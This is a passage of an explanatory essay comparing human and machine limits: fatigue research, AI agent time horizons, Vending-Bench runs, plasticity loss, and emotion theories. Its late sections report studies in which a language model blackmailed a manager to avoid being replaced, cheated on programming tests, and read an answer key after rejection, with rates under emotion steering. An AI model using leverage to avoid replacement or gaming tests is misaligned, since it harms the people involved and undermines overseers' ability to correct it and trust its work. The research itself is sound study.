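where $B$ is the amount of data in each step and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. Suppose that $S_{\min}$ is 1,000. When $B$ equals the critical size, the model needs 2,000 steps. With ten times as much data per step it needs 1,100, and with a hundred times as much it needs 1,010. It can never need fewer than 1,000, because each step starts from what the previous one achieved. More copies make each step more reliable, but after a point they hardly reduce the number of steps.

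The same is true of lessons that build on one another. If a million people each attended the first day of a mathematics degree, they still wouldn't collectively know any second-year mathematics. If a subject consists of 1,000 day-long lessons, each of which makes sense only after the one before, a million copies working at human speed need 1,000 days to learn it, the same as a single student. They can shorten this by trying many ways of teaching each lesson and sharing the best, or by thinking faster. At Steinhardt's forecast of five times human speed, the course would take 200 days.

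## Fatigue and performance over long work

People tire, so Bostrom lists freedom from fatigue among the advantages of machines. Fatigue here means a decline in performance or willingness to work that is caused by previous work and goes away with rest. The everyday word "tired" also covers several other conditions, which have different causes.

### Four ways to be tired

Sleepiness comes from too little sleep or from working at night, and only sleep cures it. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for newly qualified doctors. The doctors made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts and fewer weekly hours.

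Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines even in people who have slept well. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

Mental fatigue builds up during demanding work. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) examined how often hospital staff washed their hands when the rules required it. The rate fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift and was higher after longer breaks between shifts. Physical fatigue may also have contributed to the decline.

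Boredom comes from having too little to do, or nothing that seems worth doing. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had volunteers supervise simulated drones for four hours with very little to do. The volunteers were distracted almost half the time. Unlike a tired person, who needs a break, a bored person usually recovers as soon as something interesting happens.

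Experimenters can easily mistake boredom for fatigue. *Operational drift*, a critique of research on whether time in nature restores attention, notes that only 29% of the studies in one meta-analysis explicitly tired their participants first. Some influential studies used tasks of 5 to 10 minutes, which may only bore people. Experimenters can also miss real fatigue. According to *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, activity at the front of the brain can increase during a long task, which seems to delay the decline in performance.

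### A bodily cost, or a signal to do something else

Mental fatigue might result from some physical process in the brain. Wiehler and colleagues (2022) made the best-known recent case for this in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*. Two groups did mental tasks for 6.25 hours, one a demanding version and the other an easy version. During that time, the researchers scanned participants using magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates how much of a substance a brain region contains.

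In the last 75 minutes, the ratio of glutamate to a reference substance in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in deliberate control, was 10 to 11% higher in the group with the demanding tasks. There was no such difference in a visual area. The same group had also shifted towards choosing rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Neurons use glutamate to signal to one another, but too much of it outside the cells is toxic. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that glutamate builds up outside the cells during hard mental work, and that the brain makes further control take more effort to prevent damage.

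Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, checked whether the measured rise in glutamate was plausible. Most of the brain's glutamate is inside cells. If the whole increase were outside them, the concentration there would be roughly a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. The scan must therefore have detected mostly something else, perhaps a change in how cells process their fuel.

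Möller also points out that nobody scanned the participants before they started work. The difference between the groups came from a fall in glutamate in the group with easy tasks, perhaps because those tasks had become routine. He still thinks it plausible that sustained control uses up some other resource. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (Christie and Schrater, 2015) suggests that this resource is glycogen, a store of energy in the brain's support cells. In their model, the brain cuts back on effort well before the store is empty, to save glycogen for later.

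Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) offer a different explanation in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*. Some mental processes can serve only one task at a time. In their model, the feeling of effort is the brain's estimate of what it gives up by not using those processes for something else. The feeling grows as the current task becomes less rewarding or the alternatives become more rewarding. This would explain why someone too tired to finish a tax return can happily start a difficult video game.

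Some evidence suggests that the brain computes fatigue and doesn't merely run low on a resource. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) temporarily disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation, then let people choose whether to do more mental work. According to their model of the choices, the disruption reduced the effect of fatigue from earlier effort. This would be surprising if fatigue were only the depletion of a resource, but it fits Christie and Schrater's account, in which a bodily reserve and a rule for using it both matter.

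### Willpower and hungry judges

Two famous findings once seemed to show that mental fatigue sets in quickly and distorts important decisions. One was evidence for ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower. In *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998), Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits. Students who had to eat radishes instead of the biscuits later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the biscuits lasted about 19.

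Much larger experiments found almost no effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people, and found an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations across 36 laboratories, although Vohs had helped develop the theory. At that size, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 52% of the time.

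These experiments used tasks that lasted minutes, so they are evidence against the idea that willpower runs out in minutes, but they provide little evidence about a full day's work. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) tired people for 60 to 90 minutes while a control group watched relaxing videos. They concluded in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* that fatigue makes people's economic choices less stable.

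*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a meal break.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then pointed out that granting a request takes longer than refusing one, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, mostly refusals will be left for the end of the session.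 His simulations suggest that this could produce much of the decline even if judges never tired. Some real effect may remain, but the original figures almost certainly exaggerate it.

### What a machine would inherit

If fatigue comes from a buildup of glutamate or a shortage of glycogen, a computer would not tire, because it has neither substance. A faithful upload of a human brain would have simulated versions of both, so it could still tire.

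Kurzban's explanation doesn't depend on biology in this way, because any agent with limited resources needs a rule for when to stop or switch. A program searching for bugs in a piece of software might find eight in the first hour, four in the second and two in the third. If it could find three an hour in another piece, it should switch after two hours. Without such a rule, it might search the first piece forever.

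But a machine could follow a rule like this without getting tired. It would compare what the next hour would achieve on its current task and on others, and the hours already worked would matter only if they had used up the easy gains. If the task stayed equally worthwhile, the machine could continue for a year without slowing down, and a night's rest wouldn't change a decision to stop. An operator who can run a second copy on another task also loses less by keeping the first at work, as long as there is enough hardware.

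Present AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, sometimes stop for no good reason. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost every agent spent most of the time in a waiting state that the company calls sleep, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. None earned any revenue. The agents had no fatigue to recover from, and waiting did nothing to restore them, so the long waits look like the result of a bad rule for choosing what to do next. This evidence comes only from a company's blog post about one short trial.

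An operator could restore a tired upload from a rested copy of it. Sotala credits this idea to Carl Shulman, who has written about the economics of uploads. Shulman also suggested editing the upload's brain state to remove the effects of fatigue.

A restored copy remembers nothing that happened after it was saved. If each copy worked for eight hours and spent the first half hour reading its predecessor's notes, the operator would lose only about 6% of the working time. The loss would be much greater in work that depends on understanding that is hard to write down. Editing the mind instead would preserve its memories, but Sotala warns that a mind which changes its own motivation may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or make itself believe it is achieving them when it isn't.

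Language models already start every new conversation from the same saved state. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, and each new token depends only on the weights, the text in the context window and some randomness. Given the same text, a model will therefore behave the same way after a year of continuous use as on the first day. Past work can't tire the model directly and can affect it only through what has accumulated in the context window, in any notes the model keeps or in the situation it has to deal with.

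### A half-life for AI agents

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The agent may need much less time, so a long horizon doesn't show that it can keep working for that long.

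Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Each minute's worth of human work carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, however far the agent has already got. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works, a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work means a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The philosopher Toby Ord compares this to radioactive decay, in which an atom that has survived for a year is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. An agent that got tired would become more likely to fail the longer it worked.

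The model predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

$$t_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,h \approx 0.32\,h$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original figures were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. The predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

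Part of the gap may be chance. METR gave a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and with the lowest of these values the model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. But the gap could also mean that the risk isn't constant. By early 2026 Ord had changed his mind, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula:

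$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

If $k$ is 1, the formula is Ord's original model. The risk of failure rises during a task if $k$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6 by Ord's reading, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant risk ($k$ = 1) | Typical AI agent ($k$ = 0.6) | People ($k$ = 0.37) |
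|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Opus 4.5's two horizons would require a $k$ of about 0.48, which is between the values for the typical agent and for people. Ord had therefore expected the model's $k$ to be closer to the human value than other agents' are, but the fit to all the data gave a value similar to theirs. This puzzled him, and he suspects noise is the cause.

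Taken literally, these numbers mean that neither agents nor people tire. People do tire, yet they have the lower $k$, so the curve is a poor test of fatigue in machines. Ord's 2025 paper notes that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. He compares this with a prediction of 6.25% at 12 hours, but his formula gives 0.4%, so the discrepancy is much larger than he says.

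But the curve mixes tasks of different difficulty, as Ord had suspected in a footnote. For example, an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half would succeed on 61% of 20-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, but appears to fall steeply as tasks get longer because it already fails almost all of the difficult ones and has few successes left to lose there.

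Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the standard horizon curves can't rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice as at a two-hour task once, because the total risk is the same. If the risk rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so the single task with the same chance of success as two one-hour successes is shorter than two hours.

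In METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate for the leading models implies that succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one attempt at a task of about 86 minutes. This points to a rising risk of failure. The data did not clearly show a falling risk for any model in Zhao's main analyses. But the result for the leading models disappears when Zhao includes only tasks for which human completion times were measured rather than estimated. It would also be wrong if attempts tended to succeed or fail together for an unrelated reason, such as a fault on a shared server. Zhao's paper is a recent preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it personally.

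Even if the risk of failure rose, fatigue wouldn't necessarily be the cause. Early mistakes may make later ones more likely, or the difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task to find out.

The newest systems also exceed what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

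### A year with a vending machine

A simulated business can keep an agent at work far longer than METR's tasks do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a vending machine to run. The models had to order stock by email, set prices, and pay a $2 daily fee. Each job is easy, but a typical run used about 25 million tokens.

Vending-Bench tested how well language models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the only person tested, who spent five hours on the task. But in its worst run the model sold nothing. It assumed an order had arrived on the morning it was due, although the goods came later that day. When it couldn't stock the machine, it declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the daily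 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a crime. A person would probably have checked the storeroom again that afternoon.

Other models failed in similar ways. One run of OpenAI's o3-mini also started to go wrong over a delivery, and the model later described commands instead of issuing them for about 1,300 messages. Models also used their tools less as the simulated months passed. A fixed model can't be exhausted, so something in its context window must have caused these failures, though they might look like exhaustion.

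The models may have failed because their context windows filled up, since language models tend to be less accurate over long inputs. Backlund and Petersson limited each model's window to the last 30,000 tokens and compared the day it filled up with the day sales stopped. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, though, versions with larger windows did worse. A full window may therefore contribute to the failures, but it doesn't explain them by itself.

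The content of the text seems to matter as well as its length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) gave models a plan for looking up numbers and keeping a running total. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier steps, the model made more mistakes on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. This suggests how one misread delivery could ruin a year, since the mistake stays in the record and the model uses the record as a guide to what comes next. Sleep wouldn't help with this as it does with human fatigue, but deleting the misleading text might.

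Newer models have largely stopped failing in this way. In Andon Labs' harder *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout and show no sign of decline. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, which was less than the older Claude Opus 5 made. Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from *Vending-Bench 2*'s better tools for notes and reminders.

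An agent can work steadily for a long time and still make poor decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' own estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same year, four times Astra's result. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every visit to restock a machine costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed reordering rules. Today's best agents seem to be limited more by repeating poor decisions than by anything like exhaustion.

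### Networks that stop learning

All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed. A model that kept learning from its work might gradually lose the ability to learn.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a neural network can become worse at learning new tasks as its training continues. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy on a new pair fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th pair, roughly what a network with a single layer could manage. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses its old skills.

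Many of the network's units no longer responded to any input, its weights had grown very large, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another. Dohare and colleagues kept the network able to learn by continually resetting a small number of its least useful units to random values.

Later work suggests ordinary methods can also help. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) got good results by combining two standard techniques, one that keeps the signals in each layer within a steady range and one that keeps the weights small. Language models can have a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small model, OLMo-1B, after further training to follow instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2%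 worse on several tests than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion.

Loss of plasticity resembles ageing more than fatigue, because it builds up over a network's whole history of learning and a pause does not reverse it. Unlike an ageing person, a network can have its worn-out parts reset, and its operator can restore an earlier copy. That copy would learn easily again but, like the upload restored from its rested state, would lack everything the network had learned since.

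## Emotion as a disturbance and as a guide

People often imagine a superintelligence as unemotional and count this as an advantage. "Emotion" can mean a felt experience, such as fear, or bodily arousal, such as a racing heart and sweaty hands. It can also mean a control function that interrupts what a mind is doing, sets its priorities and marks outcomes as good or bad.

Emotion's control function, bodily arousal and felt experience can occur separately. A smoke alarm interrupts people without feeling anything, and an injection of adrenaline makes the heart race when there is nothing to fear. Bodily arousal is easy to rule out for most machines because a computer has no heart to race, but nobody knows how to test a machine for felt experience. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that evidence about what a state causes can't establish that anyone feels it. The comparison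 here concerns the control function and leaves open whether any machine feels.

### Stress, hunger and arousal

Strong emotion can reduce the working memory people use to reason. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of experiments that put people under brief stress, for example by making them give a speech to unfriendly judges. Stress lowered performance on working-memory tests by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen calm one about 56% of the time.

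Stress seems to affect the manipulation of information more than its storage. In *Cold Pressor Stress Impairs Performance on Working Memory Tasks Requiring Executive Functions in Healthy Young Men* (Schoofs, Wolf and Smeets, 2009), young men held a hand in ice water before a memory test. They did worse at repeating digits backwards but not forwards. These effects are modest, but they may be larger in a real emergency, which frightens people more than experimenters ethically can.

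Emotion also changes what people want, and they are bad at predicting the change. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the "hot-cold empathy gap". Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, asked male students about their likely sexual behaviour, some while aroused and some while not. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 88 on a 100-point scale when calm and 69 when aroused. The study had only 35 participants, and the questions were hypothetical.

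A gap like this shows that people are inconsistent, but not which answer is the mistake. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) comes closer to identifying the mistake. Office workers chose a snack for the following week, to be delivered at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Today's hunger has no bearing on what someone will want next week, so it seems to distort the choice.

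### Simon's argument for interrupts

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought a mind with limited attention needs something like emotion. His paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's objection that computer programs pursued one goal at a time and had no feelings.

Simon began with the case of a mind that has many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. It has to know when to stop working on a goal. It can stop when it has reached the goal, or when the result is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". It can also stop when it has run out of time ("impatience") or when several attempts have failed ("discouragement"). It then moves on to the next goal in the queue.

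A queue works well only when nothing is urgent, since a person who finishes a chapter before reacting to a fire may not survive. Simon concluded that the mind also needs an interrupt system, a process that monitors for trouble while the main work goes on and can set that work aside. In people, the trigger can be a sudden event, a bodily need or a worrying thought. Simon identified emotion with this system. He thought bodily arousal usually followed the interruption rather than causing it, since animals still showed emotional behaviour after surgery had cut much of the connection between the brain and the nerves that control arousal.

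The theory also explains why emotion can be so disruptive. An interruption normally starts a useful response, but an intense alarm that doesn't stop keeps interrupting the response too, and the person never finishes escaping or fixing the problem. Practice reduces this disruption. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk.

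Simon thought emotion was strongest in dealings with other people because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. He gave a design argument and reported no new experiment, and he admitted that the theory probably didn't cover experiences like being moved by music. But his argument shows that a mind could need interrupts even if it had no body and felt nothing.

### Damasio's patients

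The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a different case for emotion, based on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost tissue there because of a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt in a foolish business venture and could talk about his misfortunes without any sign of distress.

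Another patient with similar damage drove to Damasio's laboratory on an icy day. He saw the driver ahead brake in panic and skid off the road, then calmly drove across the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, and when Damasio suggested the second date, he accepted it at once. His lack of emotion helped him on the ice, but it also seemed to leave him unable to see that the choice of date wasn't worth half an hour.

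Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily reactions to options, such as a slight tightening of the stomach at the thought of a risky investment. These "somatic markers" steer people away from bad options before they have thought them through. His group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues described in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards from four decks, without being told how the decks differ.

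| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in the first 10 cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then measured how much players' hands sweated. After about ten cards, the ten healthy players began to sweat more just before they reached for a bad deck. Most had no idea yet what was wrong with it, and they reported a hunch only at about card 50. By card 80, seven could explain how the decks worked. The other three never could, but they still chose well. The six patients showed no such reaction, and three of them kept choosing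 the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged this in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. The original experimenters had asked vague questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 players to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so this knowledge could explain their choices without an unconscious signal from the body.

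In a reply the next year, Damasio's group said the hypothesis had never required the signals to be unconscious. They pointed to the three patients who knew the right strategy and didn't follow it. That is a fair point about the patients, but with it the group gave up the most striking claim of the 1997 paper, that people's bodies respond to the risk in a choice before they are conscious of it.

A simpler explanation is that the patients may mainly have had trouble dropping a preference they had already formed. The first few cards from decks A and B bring large gains and no losses, so players learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, rearranged the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage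 then did as well as healthy players.

The sweating is also ambiguous. Tomb and colleagues (2002), in *Do Somatic Markers Mediate Decisions on the Gambling Task?*, changed the stakes so that the good decks had the larger gains and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks. Damasio's group answered that a bodily signal can mark an option as either good or bad. If so, sweating alone can't show whether the signal encourages a choice or discourages it.

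In *Decision Making in Patients with Spinal Cord Damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal injuries high in the neck, who get much less feedback from their bodies. These patients did as well as uninjured people on the Iowa gambling task. Damasio's theory can accommodate this result because it allows the brain to simulate a bodily reaction without the body producing one. But if a simulated reaction is enough, the body isn't essential, and a machine could have an equivalent of that simulation.

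The task therefore only weakly supports the idea that good decisions depend on bodily arousal. The patients' lives are better evidence that a person can lose the ability to weigh options properly while their intelligence remains intact. This evidence is also limited, because brain injuries rarely remove only emotion.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

Nobody designed language models to have emotions, but researchers have found that models represent emotion concepts internally and that these representations affect what they do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 such concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, all about a character who was experiencing it. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for emotion $e$ and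 subtracted the average for all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

The researchers filtered out patterns that also occur in neutral text, which left an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal numbers. These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when only the number of milligrams changed in a user's message about taking a painkiller.

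To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted them while the model was working, a method known as steering:

$$h' = h + s\,n\,\hat{v}_e$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, $n$ is the typical length of $h$, and $s$ is the strength of the steering. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the manager in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model resorted to blackmail.

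| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

This experiment used an early version of the model because the finished version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another experiment, the model had to write programs that could not honestly pass all their tests. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly increased it. Both figures come from a steered model, so they don't show how much desperation adds to normal behaviour. On one of the seven tasks, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time, and moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 100%.

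A model doesn't necessarily behave well under positive emotions or badly under negative ones. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but extreme anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. *Reducing* nervousness also led to more blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts about it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, likewise found that effects didn't simply increase with the strength of an emotion, and that some emotions improved both performance and safety.

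These representations can be active even when the model's tone is calm. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate" in the programming task, it cheated more, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

The vectors also differ from human moods. Someone who has received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model can still reactivate an earlier emotion by drawing on earlier text.

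Similar representations exist in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the expected effect in all nine models tested, the smallest with only 124 million weights. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotion representations are consistent across languages.

Steering might exaggerate their importance, because it can push a model into states that ordinary text rarely produces. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) describes a study in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg steered models along a "pain" direction. Harmful choices rose from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%. But when the researchers used text to activate the same direction, the models never chose the harmful option.

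### Rejection and distressing text

Text alone can still change a model's behaviour. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In the longest test, with seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B reached 5 or more. The model's average score rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth, and some replies turned into apologies and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but less than 1% of conversations with models from other families reached 5.

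Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection affects a model's behavior as well as its tone. Without any steering, Gemma read an answer key 38 percentage points more often after they had rejected its answers. This could be ordinary strategy, since a model whose own answers keep failing has more reason to look for the right one. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on its own narrated solutions and gave it the same history of rejection. It then showed less frustration and broke fewer rules. This makes it less likely that strategy alone explains the behavior, although the fine-tuning may have changed other things, and they call their results preliminary.

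In an earlier experiment, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80 (*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, 2025). It initially scored about 31. According to Klement's summary in *when anxiety becomes too pervasive*, its average score rose to 67.8 after it read accounts of accidents and violence, and relaxation exercises lowered it to 44.4. The questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, and the University of Zurich noted that the effect of such changes on its performance was not yet known.

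Newer models also respond to a user's fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared answers to patients with a brain aneurysm, some afraid that it would rupture and others afraid of the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with sympathy in 85% of its answers to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of its answers to those who feared treatment. It opened with its recommendation in 4.5% of answers to the first group and 30% of answers to the second. A good doctor might also answer the two groups differently, so this difference isn't necessarily a fault.

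### The objection from imitation

All these models learned from human writing, which is full of frightened, angry and desperate people. To predict what a desperate character will do next, a model has to represent desperation. Zare points out that a model could inherit the relations among human emotion concepts this way without having emotions. Steering doesn't refute this, because altering a concept the model uses to predict text would change the text whether or not the model has emotions.

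Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the representations probably come from human text. They also found that the model uses the same vectors for itself, its users and fictional characters. But a language model works by playing an assistant, so whatever determines the character's behaviour determines the model's. The model doesn't have to be desperate to act as a desperate character would, and if it has access to a company's email, it can carry out real blackmail.

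The objection is therefore strong against claims that models feel, but much weaker against claims about how they behave. Imitation also can't explain all the differences between models. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after their training as assistants. Before that training, all three expressed similar amounts of distress, but the training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Models learn to express emotion from human text, but developers have a large influence on how much they express.

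Zare suggests looking for states that follow a system's own history and circumstances and that human concepts can't fully explain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget with work still to do. Token use is part of the model's own situation, but people also write desperately about deadlines, so the example doesn't show whether human concepts could fully explain the state.

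### What a superintelligence would still need

An artificial mind built without human text might have no representation of fear, but it would still have to notice emergencies, stop unproductive work and give weight to outcomes.

Explicit calculation could do much of this. Suppose a machine notices a possible fire. If the probability of a real fire is $p$, the loss from ignoring it is $L$ and the cost of breaking off work is $c$, it should respond when

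$$pL > c$$

If an alarm signals a 1% chance of a fire that would cost $1 million, and the interruption costs $1,000, the machine should respond, because the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is $10,000. This is true even though 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false. So many false alarms would wear a person down, while a machine would only have to switch tasks.

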